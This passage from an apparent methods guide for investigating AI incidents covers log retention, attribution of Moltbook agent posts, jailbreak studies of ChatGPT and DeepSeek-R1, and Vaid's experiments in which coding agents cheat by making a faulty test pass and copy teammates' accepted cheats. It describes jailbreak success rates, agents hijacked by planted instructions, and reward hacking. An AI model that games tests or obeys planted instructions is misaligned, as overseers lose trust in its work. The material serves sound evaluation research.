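| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do, what access it requires | Each action and reply, errors, how the agent got access, the tool's state before, during and after |

Developers already keep some of this evidence, but often not for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period similar to Anthropic's, extended once an investigation starts. They suggest longer storage for agents that handle money, use people's accounts or do other risky work.

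Cost is the weakest objection to keeping logs, at least when they contain only text. Suppose a company handles a million agent runs a day, each with a one-megabyte log. Thirty days of logs would fill 30 terabytes and cost about $700 a month to store at a typical cloud price of $23 a terabyte. If the company also saved screenshots of every screen the agents used, the logs might be 100 times larger and cost about $70,000 a month. That would be a significant expense for a small firm, but a company with a million runs a day could probably afford it.

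Privacy is a better objection, because an agent's logs may contain emails, passwords and medical details, often about people who never agreed to use the agent. A large store of logs would also attract thieves. Redaction protects those people but can remove evidence of what caused the incident. In the EchoLeak case, an investigator who couldn't read the email would have missed the attack. Keeping logs briefly by default, and longer for risky uses, seems a fair compromise, although it will lose evidence of incidents that nobody notices for a month.

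Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as their scaffolding and training methods. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators examine the system on the company's premises or through a restricted API. This protects the secrets, but the public then has to trust a small group whose evidence it can't see. To make that group more accountable, Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing part of the data, or regular summaries for oversight bodies.

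Legal uncertainty may discourage good record-keeping more than anything else does. A detailed log can help someone sue the company that kept it, and a company that stores little has less to hand over. Where no law requires these records, companies can choose whether to keep or share them, so an outside team's first message should ask the company to stop deleting the relevant logs. The request should give the dates, the accounts and any conversation identifiers so that staff can find the records.

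## Finding out what caused the behaviour

A well-preserved post doesn't show whether an agent wrote it, let alone why. Suppose a team has a verified copy of a Moltbook post declaring that humans are obsolete. At least six causes, alone or together, could have produced it.

The model may write such posts with very little prompting. Platformer reported that Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI, connected his own agent to Moltbook and found that its posts were much like the others there. He also noted that copies of Claude tend to end up discussing consciousness when they talk to each other.

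An agent's owner may have asked for the behaviour in advance. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent follows configuration files in which its owner sets its personality, beliefs and posting rules. Riegler told Simula that troublemakers such as the agents "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan" "were instructed to have this behaviour". The names make that plausible, but a copy of the instructions would be stronger evidence. An owner can also type a direct order at any time.

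Moltbook gave agents a file called SKILL.md that suggested topics such as "start a discussion about AI/agent life". Agents could also imitate one another. Fortune explained that once one agent posts about robot consciousness, every agent that opens the post has it in the text it works from, and similar posts follow. A person may also have written a given post and published it under an agent's name.

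| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own tendency | The same model writes similar posts with a plain configuration and no other posts to read | Anyone who can still use the model |
| Configuration file | The file asks for the behaviour, which stops when someone deletes that passage | The owner |
| Direct instruction | The transcript has the owner's order just before the post | The owner |
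| The platform's prompts | Posts follow the site's suggestions and change when the suggestions change | Anyone with dated copies of the site's instructions |
| Imitation | Agents that had read similar posts write them far more often than agents that had not | Owners, and researchers who run their own agents |
| A person posting as an agent | The agent's transcript has no trace of the post, or the site's logs record a request from other software | The owner and the platform |

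An owner might give an agent a gloomy personality, and the agent might then read ten hostile posts before writing its own. Neither the personality nor the ten posts are the whole cause, but a team can still ask whether the agent would have written its post without one of them.

### What outsiders knew in the first week

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes finding a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Moltbook had set no access rules, so the key opened the whole database, including the table of owners. The 1.5 million registered agents had about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit registrations, and Nagli told Nolan he could have registered a million agents in minutes. A person could also post as an "agent" by sending the site an ordinary web request.

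The technology news site 404 Media reported that the exposed database let anyone take control of any agent and post whatever they wanted. According to Wiz's log, Moltbook closed the last security hole at 01:00 UTC on 1 February. Someone who had already copied an agent's key could presumably have kept using it until the site cancelled all the keys on 3 February.

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how harmful content spreads online, examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days. Li quotes its conclusion that attribution was "fundamentally ambiguous", because people could influence the agents through several channels that the site's design couldn't block. Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts* reports that some people said they, not their bots, had written some of the most alarming posts. These claims need checking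 too, because taking credit for a famous post brings attention. The person could prove control of the account by posting from it again, but that wouldn't prove who wrote the original.

This evidence showed that people could have written the posts, but not how many they wrote. Wiz went further and called the site "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The 88-to-1 ratio only weakly supports that claim, because it counts registrations and most registered agents never posted. Li identified 18,651 owner accounts in a dataset with 55,932 posting agents, or about three agents per owner. Some people probably had several owner accounts, since 31 per cent of those accounts had no followers. Even if some people did own many agents, that would not show that they dictated the agents' posts.

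Other researchers made the opposite mistake. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), a paper from the same month, describes Moltbook as having "no human users in the interaction loop", which nobody outside the company could have known.

### Li's timing method

Li used timestamps to try to determine whether agents were posting on their own or on their owners' orders. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", which wakes an agent at set intervals to read Moltbook and decide whether to post. Li took the interval to be four hours or more, based on the site's instruction file. An agent left alone should then post at fairly even intervals, and repeated orders from its owner will make the timing uneven.

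Li measured unevenness with the coefficient of variation, *C*. If *s* is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts and *ḡ* is their mean,

$$C = \frac{s}{\bar{g}}$$

Dividing by the mean interval between posts lets researchers compare agents that post every four hours with agents that post every twelve. Li classed agents with a value below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear.

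For example, suppose two agents each make five posts, with four gaps between them. The first agent's gaps are 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. Their mean is 4 hours and their standard deviation is 0.71 hours, so *C* is 0.18 and the agent counts as autonomous. The second agent's gaps are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 14 hours. Their mean is also 4 hours, but their standard deviation is 5.78 hours, so *C* is 1.44 and the agent counts as human-influenced.

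Li required at least five posts, which left 9,838 of the 55,932 authors.

| Coefficient | Li's reading | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These shares apply only to the busiest sixth of authors. 10a Labs cited the result as an estimate that a majority of "active accounts" may involve human influence, which is fair only if "active" means at least five posts in two weeks.

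Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines, including consciousness, the crustacean religion and hostility to humans. None came from a clearly autonomous account, and Li concluded that people had probably staged most of these themes. But Li could score only four of the six first posters. If 15.3 per cent of scorable authors are autonomous, four picked at random would include none 51 per cent of the time (0.847⁴), so this result is weak evidence of staging.

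The search for first posts was also crude. It classed a post as anti-human if it contained phrases such as "humans are", and as being about consciousness if it contained the word "existence". The earliest "consciousness" post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought such sophisticated content suggested careful human composition, but current models can easily write it. Even if a person wrote that post, that wouldn't explain the other 14,782 items that matched Li's consciousness keywords.

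### Where the score goes wrong

An agent can wake on a perfect schedule and still post unevenly, because it doesn't have to post every time. Suppose it posts with probability *p* at each heartbeat, independently of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1−*p*)/*p*. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$C = \sqrt{1-p}$$

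The coefficient does not depend on the length of the heartbeat. An agent that posts at one heartbeat in five has a coefficient of about 0.89, which puts it in the unclear band even though no human has intervened. To score below 0.5 over the long run, it would have to post at more than three heartbeats in four. With only four gaps to measure, some of these agents will also score above 1.0 by chance.

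The heartbeat may have been much shorter than Li assumed. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* puts it at 30 minutes. An agent that woke that often and posted five times a day would have a coefficient of about 0.95. The agents that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour heartbeat gives only six chances a day to post. They may have posted several times per heartbeat or woken more often, or some may have had no heartbeat at all.

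A person can write a short script that posts every hour, and the script's coefficient will be close to zero. In one group of 156 similar posts, Li attributed 64 per cent to autonomous authors and described the subject as technical discussion of "CLAW Mint". The topic analysis in *The Moltbook Files* groups "claw" with "mbc20", the token scheme whose automatic entries flooded the site on 9 February. The authors Li classed as autonomous may well have been scripts that somebody set up to collect tokens.

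Li recognised this possibility when looking at comments. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4 per cent of those collected up to 5 February, nearly all on that day. When two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li took this mechanical timing as evidence of a single human operator with a script, but accepted that the comments were more varied than usual, which counts somewhat against a single operator. The timing is better evidence than the coefficient, because independent agents would rarely follow one another so closely on 877 posts. But regular timing can't be a sign of human control in comments and of autonomy in posts unless there is other evidence to distinguish the two.

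Time of day has the same weakness as evidence. A study cited in *The Moltbook Files* reported that activity on Moltbook peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggested that people were often triggering the posts. But many agents ran on their owners' computers, which people tend to switch on in the morning, so activity could have peaked at those hours even if the agents were posting on their own.

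Li had no posts known to be autonomous or human-prompted, and named this as a limitation. A team could have produced some in two days by running 20 agents with the same model and configuration, leaving ten alone and prompting the other ten at irregular times. At one post every four hours, each agent would make five posts in 16 hours. The team could then count how many agents in each group the coefficient misclassified. Twenty agents would give only a rough error rate, but that would be better than having none.

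### The shutdown as an experiment

Li had no labelled examples and instead used the 44-hour shutdown as a natural experiment, since it was an outside event that changed conditions for every agent. Li expected that owners who were actively prompting their agents would be the first to notice the restart and reconnect them. Irregular authors did make up 87.7 per cent of those who posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9 per cent overall.

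The 36.9 per cent conflicts with the overall share of 54.8 per cent given in the rest of the paper. It comes from the first version, in which Li had classed 2,877 of 7,807 authors as human-influenced. The second version reprints the comparison with the same test statistic, although Li had since changed the rules for classifying authors. Using 54.8 per cent would shrink the difference from 51 percentage points to 33, assuming the 87.7 per cent is unchanged under the new rules. Li gives no recalculated figure.

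A difference of 33 points would still be large, but the shutdown could have produced much of it. Consider an agent that posts exactly every four hours, with 20 four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap while the site was down. Its coefficient is 1.44, the same as the erratic agent's in the earlier example. Li describes removing gaps shorter than one second but not the shutdown gap. If Li left that gap in, perfectly regular agents that posted before the shutdown and came straight back would count as human-influenced even if nobody had prompted them, while regular agents that posted only before or only after it would not. Li could have avoided this by scoring each agent on its posts before the shutdown and then checking which agents returned first.

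Li also cites an opposite result as support. The autonomous share of authors rose from 9.2 per cent between 30 January and 2 February to 47.9 per cent between 3 and 6 February. Li attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents, which needed no manual reconnection and so resumed before people did. Elsewhere in the same paper, Li writes that every agent needed reconnecting and that the human-influenced ones came back first. If both patterns count as confirmation, it is hard to think of a result that would count against Li's account.

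Li gives two dates for the start of the shutdown, and the discrepancy also matters for finding the cause. Wiz's log supports the later date, because the firm was still reporting security holes to Moltbook, and Moltbook was still fixing them, in the early hours of 1 February. The earlier date may be a mistake, but Li's description of the data processing gives it as the dividing line between posts made before and after the breach.

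### Two versions, five days apart

Li's two versions differ in their methods and results as well as in the amount of data.

| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Posts needed to score an author | 3 | 5 |
| Activity used for timing | Posts and comments | Posts only |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Human-influenced | 36.9% | 54.8% |
| Link between timing and content | Significant | Not significant (*P* = 0.20) |
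| Link between timing and type of owner | Significant | Not significant (*P* = 0.42) |
| Threads with more comments on average | Autonomous (24.8 against 21.8) | Human-influenced (24.3 against 14.7) |

The most important change is in how the timing signal relates to other evidence. In the first version, 18.3 per cent of the most regular agents had owners with no Twitter followers, compared with 28.5 per cent of the most irregular. Promotional and similar content also rose with irregularity. Li concluded that the timing signal "converges" with independent indicators, arguing that if the coefficient merely measured random variation, there should be "no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles".

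Five days later, with more data and a cleaner measure, there was no significant relationship with either. By the first version's reasoning, this should have counted against the method. Li instead called the lack of association "informative", arguing that timing, content and ownership capture different kinds of human involvement. That is possible, since an owner can schedule advertisements at regular hours. But two of the findings that had supported the method no longer did, and the remaining evidence for it came mainly from the shutdown.

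The reversal in comments shows why researchers should be wary of explanations that come too easily. In the first version, autonomous threads drew more comments, and Li suggested that agents preferred posts by other autonomous agents. When the result flipped, Li suggested that humans were better at writing posts that provoke replies. Li offered no separate evidence for the first explanation. For the second, Li noted that the opening posts of human-influenced threads were longer, with an average of 119 words against 67, but length alone doesn't show that a post was written to provoke replies.

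Li deserves credit for publishing the unfavourable tests along with the code. But Li still writes in the second version that the longer data "refine but do not alter the core findings", which overstates how well those findings held up. The work supports the narrower claim that many frequent posters had irregular timing and a few accounts were almost certainly under common control. The coefficient doesn't establish that people prompted most of the famous posts, though they may well have.

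### Who wrote the words

GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* at first seems to contradict Li. GPTZero sells software that estimates whether a person or a model wrote a text. Its researchers ran the software on 134 posts from a single crawl and published the results after Meta bought Moltbook. The software classified 117 posts (87.3 per cent) as AI-written, seven as mixed and eight (6.0 per cent) as human-written.

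Both estimates could be right, because they measure different things. If an owner tells an agent to write a manifesto against humanity, GPTZero's detector should class the post as AI-written, since the model wrote the words. A perfect version of Li's method would class the same post as human-influenced, since the idea came from the owner. A detector helps mainly with the last explanation in the table, a person posting as an agent, and even then it could miss someone who pasted in text from a chatbot.

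The sample is also small. The detector classed eight of 134 posts as human-written, so the true share of human-written posts could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 11 per cent, before allowing for the detector's mistakes. If it wrongly classed just 2 per cent of AI-written posts as human, two or three of the eight would actually be AI-written. GPTZero also reported that these eight posts drew about 42 per cent of all comments, but one or two busy threads could account for that, as the company more or less acknowledged.

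### Comparison with a control group

Li's before-and-after comparison shows why attribution needs a control group, a similar set of cases without the suspected cause. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43 per cent of content before the shutdown to 0.06 per cent after the restart, and Li took this sevenfold drop as strong evidence that people had been driving them. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributed to the site's own suggestions, also fell, from 17.2 to 4.4 per cent. That was a steeper drop than the one in talk of consciousness, which Li attributed to people. A large fall after the restart therefore isn't enough to distinguish the effect of human prompting from that of the site's suggestions.

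*The Moltbook Files* used a proper control group for a different question, whether text from Moltbook would harm a future model trained on it. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which means they trained the finished model further on new text. One set of copies was trained on about 232,000 Moltbook posts, and the control set on the same number of Reddit posts with the same settings. The researchers trained each set at three strengths and then gave every copy TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The table shows the share of questions for which each copy preferred the true answer.

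| Strength of training | Moltbook posts | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Low | 23.1% | 20.9% |
| Medium | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| High | 18.7% | 21.4% |

At high strength, Moltbook posts cut the model's truthfulness from 0.366 to 0.187, or by about half, and Reddit posts produced 85 per cent of the same fall. The remaining difference is 2.7 percentage points, or about 22 of the test's 817 questions, which could be chance. At low strength, Reddit posts did slightly more damage than Moltbook posts. Without the Reddit comparison, the team could have attributed the whole fall to learning from AI agents.

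The team also had another model score the copies' answers to open questions for alignment, roughly whether the answers reflected good values and intentions. The original scored 93 out of 100. At medium strength, the Moltbook copy scored 80 and the Reddit copy 75, each with a margin of error of about 15 points or more. Here too, the Moltbook text had no effect beyond that of the Reddit text.

The researchers concluded that fine-tuning on social media in general lowers truthfulness. Their design doesn't quite show that, because they didn't train a third set of copies on other text, such as encyclopedia articles, and any text might have had the same effect at these settings. They also tested only one base model, as they acknowledge.

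A team could use the same approach on the post about obsolete humans. It would run one model 100 times in each of four conditions: with a plain configuration, with Moltbook's instruction file added, with a page of hostile posts to read, and with both. Suppose hostile posts appeared in 2, 3, 31 and 33 of the runs, respectively. Imitation would then be a much better explanation than the platform's prompts, at least for that model, and the 2 hostile posts in the plain condition would reflect the model's own tendency. The team could do this in an afternoon, as long as the model was still available. It would still need the owner's transcript to rule out that somebody had told the agent to write the original post.

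## Testing a new or newly broken model in its first days

A saved copy of Moltbook contains only what agents happened to write. In a direct test, such as the one proposed for the post about obsolete humans, researchers choose the input, send it as often as they like and give the same input to other models. They can then measure how often a model does something and what makes it more likely, but not how often ordinary users encounter the behaviour, because users don't choose their inputs the way researchers do.

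### From one screenshot to a rate

In a hypothetical case, a programmer posts a screenshot in which a newly updated model, asked to repair a program, rewrites the failing test so that the broken program passes. The team first tries to reproduce this with the same request, files, settings and interface, starting a new conversation for each of 40 runs. The model rewrites the test in 12 of them. Even if it had never done so, the screenshot could still be genuine, because 40 runs can easily miss a rare behaviour.

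Next the team removes the sentence "all tests must pass" from the programmer's request and changes nothing else. The model now rewrites the test in only 2 of 40 runs, so the sentence probably accounts for most of the behaviour. If the team had also switched from the website to the API, it couldn't have told which change mattered.

The team also gives the original request to a rival model and to the version from before the update. If the old version rewrites the test in 11 of 40 runs, the update probably didn't cause the behavior, even if many screenshots of it appeared afterward. The team should start with whichever version may become unavailable first. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days.

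Forty runs of one request measure only how the model handles that request. For a claim about programming in general, five runs each of 40 different programs would be better evidence than 200 runs of one program. The published count should cover every run, including errors, refusals and runs with wordings the team later dropped.

### The jailbreak collections of 2022 and 2023

Much early public testing of chatbots involved jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its safety training taught it to refuse. Users were sharing them within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared by December 2023 in 14 places, including Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. The team, based mainly at CISPA, a German information security research centre, identified 1,405 of the prompts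 as jailbreaks, shared by 803 accounts. Most of those accounts shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

Shen and colleagues published early and kept collecting. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) described their collection that October, when it held 666 jailbreaks. To save time, they relied largely on the labels that users had given their own prompts, then had three people check a random 400, with almost perfect agreement. They also grouped similar jailbreaks into families, which typically reached the websites 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. A team watching only the websites would have been about three weeks late.

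They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 30 questions in each of 13 areas that the company's rules prohibited, then checked the questions for relevance. They asked every question five times with each of 55 jailbreaks, for a total of 107,250 trials, and asked the questions without a jailbreak as a control. The table shows how often three versions of GPT-3.5 answered.

| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
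|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The other columns need to be compared with the control in each area, because an average over all 13 areas hides how much the effect of jailbreaks varied. Without a jailbreak, the March version already answered 97 per cent of the questions on political lobbying, so jailbreaks could hardly raise the rate, and they lowered it to 90 per cent. For illegal activity, they raised it from 5 to 52 per cent.

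The control also helps explain what OpenAI had changed by November. Without a jailbreak, the model answered as many prohibited questions as before, so it had not become stricter in general. When Shen and colleagues attached the failed jailbreaks to harmless questions, such as the sum of one and one, the model still refused. OpenAI had probably added something that detected the jailbreaks themselves, though three less popular ones still worked more than 80 per cent of the time.

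Testers now depend less on jailbreaks shared by hobbyists, because programs can search for ones that work. Some newer models also resist familiar jailbreaks much better. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent, but three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without them. A team that tests a new model only with an old public collection of jailbreaks may find it safe merely because the developer has seen the same collection.

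### DeepSeek-R1 in its first two weeks

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. About 12 million people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within two days, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots*. By the end of the month, at least four outside groups had begun or published safety tests.

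Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, began testing on 28 January. They could start so soon because they had generated their 1,260 harmful requests the previous November for an earlier study. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from DeepSeek-R1 (12 per cent) and 15 from OpenAI's o3-mini (1.2 per cent).

That tenfold gap has two weaknesses. The full R1 was too large for Arrieta and colleagues' computer, so they used a version with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It is one of several smaller models that DeepSeek produced by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. They also used o3-mini through OpenAI's API, where a filter apparently blocked 565 of the requests before they reached the model. Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that they were in effect comparing a bare model with a complete service. Of the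 695 requests that got past the filter, 2.2 per cent produced unsafe answers, though the filter had presumably removed the most blatant requests.

The best-known test of R1 came out on Friday 31 January, from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. Cisco took 50 random requests from HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful behaviours, and had a program search for a jailbreak for each one. It succeeded with all 50, at a total cost of less than $50. Fortune (2025) wrongly described the 50 requests as common jailbreak prompts. The result shows that a persistent attacker could get through every time, but not that R1 answered every harmful question a user put to it.

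On the same day, Bachwani (2025) reported in *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* that 58 per cent of 885 jailbreak attempts had succeeded. The test used a distilled model with 8 billion parameters, whereas R1 has 671 billion. Enkrypt AI (2025) announced that R1 was 11 times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to generate harmful content. An 11-fold ratio could mean 99 per cent against 9, or 1.1 per cent against 0.1. In its headline, TechRadar changed the comparison from o1 to "other AI chatbots". Cisco, Qualys and Enkrypt AI all sell AI security products, which doesn't make their counts wrong but does give them a reason to prefer an alarming title.

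DeepSeek later added its own safety tests to a revision of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Together, the results show that a single failure rate for DeepSeek means little by itself.

| Source | What it tested | Method | Unsafe answers or successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrieta and colleagues | 70-billion distilled model | 1,260 harmful requests | 12% |
| Bachwani | 8-billion distilled model | 885 jailbreak attempts | 58% |
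| Cisco | R1 | 50 requests, with a search for a jailbreak for each | 100% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 without DeepSeek's filter | Direct questions | 25.2% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 without DeepSeek's filter | Questions with jailbreaks | 85.9% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 with DeepSeek's filter | Questions with jailbreaks | 4.3% |

All six figures could be accurate. The last two also show that someone using DeepSeek's own service might have had a very different experience from someone running the downloaded weights.

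Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety, but testing the finished model can't establish that. DeepSeek-V3 makes a better comparison, because DeepSeek built both models from the same base and trained them differently afterwards. In DeepSeek's own test, jailbreaks produced unsafe answers 36.4 per cent of the time from V3 and 85.9 per cent of the time from R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 was less safe than V3, but pointed out that R1 had not had extensive safety training. Reasoning training could have weakened R1's refusals, or DeepSeek could have spent little effort on them.

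### How much fifty requests can show

A result of 50 out of 50 does not prove a rate of 100 per cent. If an attack succeeds on a share *p* of all requests of some kind, the chance that it succeeds on *n* random ones in a row is *p* to the power *n*. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}, \qquad 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.942$$

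So Cisco could say with 95 per cent confidence that its program would succeed on at least 94 per cent of such requests. Had it failed on all 50, the upper bound on its success rate would have been 1 − 0.942, or about 6 per cent. With ten requests, the lower bound after all successes would be 74 per cent and the upper bound after all failures 26 per cent. With 300, they would be 99 and 1 per cent.

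The bounds hold only for requests like those in the sample, which here means the 400 on HarmBench's list, attacked by the same program. They don't apply to requests in other languages, long conversations or a service with a filter in front of the model.

Small samples are even less reliable for ranking models. In Cisco's comparison, 96 per cent of attacks succeeded against Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, according to Futurism. On 50 requests, that is 48 successful attacks, compared with 50 for R1. If the two models were equally weak and resisted two attacks between them, Llama would have resisted both about a quarter of the time by chance. The test is therefore not good evidence that R1 is worse than Llama.

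Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reports that harmful prompts succeeded 26 per cent of the time against o1 and 36 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 50 prompts per model, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 16 to 40 per cent for o1 and 24 to 50 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models were clearly more resistant than R1, but Cisco's sample was too small to show which of the two was more resistant.

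### Later tests by the US government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, eight months after the first tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a newer version, R1-0528, answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions that outsiders had planted in the material they were processing. CAISI tested the downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

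Cisco's main finding held up well. A different team used a fixed jailbreak instead of a search, and it still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on a later version. The contrast between Chinese and American models is harder to apply to the January results, in which Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1. CAISI chose newer American models, including GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss. Its announcement also quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to check closely which models it compared.

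CAISI worked faster in 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later. It includes a market value from 17 July, so CAISI must have edited the text after that. The assessment was more careful than most of the tests of R1, though it wasn't done within the first week.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking. Even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, the model's answers tended to contain less useful detail than before. CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten agent tasks that involved building an attack on a known software flaw but had no openly malicious wording, and it refused none of them. A team with time only for the chat questions would have overrated the safeguards.

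CAISI tested the closed American models with the filters their customers get, and GLM-5.2 without filters, as someone who downloads the model would get it. CAISI stated this difference plainly. Arrieta and colleagues were also clear about this kind of difference, but most headlines about R1 left it out. CAISI also warned that anyone who hosts an open model can remove its refusals, so testing with prompts shows only how easy the simplest kind of misuse is.

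Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model can make the model look more vulnerable than it is. Suppose each jailbreak succeeds 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If testers try all 30 on the same 30 requests and report the best, luck alone will make it appear to succeed about 22 per cent of the time, on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and scoring it on another. CAISI did this in its separate tests of agent hijacking.

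A rapid team could also copy two steps CAISI took when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, to check that it had set the model up correctly. It had also committed to its list of tests in advance, so nobody could say it had picked the ones on which V4 did badly. This mattered because V4 was level with American models about two months old on DeepSeek's chosen tests, but only with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, on CAISI's.

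### Vaid's experiments on cheating

All these tests examine a model by itself. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automatic check) when agents can see one another's work. Vaid preregistered 17 experiments, recording the design, sample size, main measure and analysis before running each one. They involved 20,111 agents from six commercial models, counting an agent once for each round it worked through.

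Every agent got a programming problem in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models then read each one without being told which condition it came from.

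Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which the system labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Imitation didn't explain why 133 of 408 team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid suspected that the cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In the next experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents that received the sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that didn't receive it. The two groups differed in more than the sentence, but lone agents without it had cheated only 7 per cent of the time, so working alone can't explain the higher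 rate.

Other experiments changed one feature at a time, all with the same model.

| What Vaid changed | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A warning from an honest teammate, with no label on the cheat | 64% | 21% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |
| The same, but a new agent took over with only written notes | 32% | 39% |

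An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after reading a warning.

Records of working agents could not have established this. If agents near a cheater often cheated too, they might have copied the cheater, or they might all have had the same model, the same faulty task and the same careless sentence in their instructions. Vaid decided which agents saw the cheat and kept everything else the same. When two groups saw identical code with different labels, any difference in their behavior beyond chance must have come from the label.

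The largest experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its size suggests. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12 per cent when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The numbers of agents imply that eight networks had the first problem and four had the second, so cheating did not spread in a third of the networks. The comparison between silence and warnings therefore rests on four networks each. Each side has 764 agents, but they influenced one another, so they can't count as 764 separate observations.

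Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. If those were 84 separate problems, the earlier formula gives an upper bound of 3.5 per cent for its cheating rate. But most of Vaid's experiments used 14 problems six times each, and the bound for 14 problems is 19 per cent. Vaid also cites Hu and colleagues, who found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

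A team that tested gpt-5.6-luna alone in its first week would have measured a cheating rate of 7 per cent and might have called the model fairly well behaved. Adding to the test a shared record with one accepted cheat would have taken perhaps another day. Even then, the team would not know how often agents in real use produce the first cheat, since Vaid planted it in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Companies that run many agents have that evidence in their logs.

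## Investigating an incident inside a company

Outsiders could not study the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face directly. The agents came from OpenAI's test runs, most used an unreleased model, and they exchanged messages on a server inside the company.

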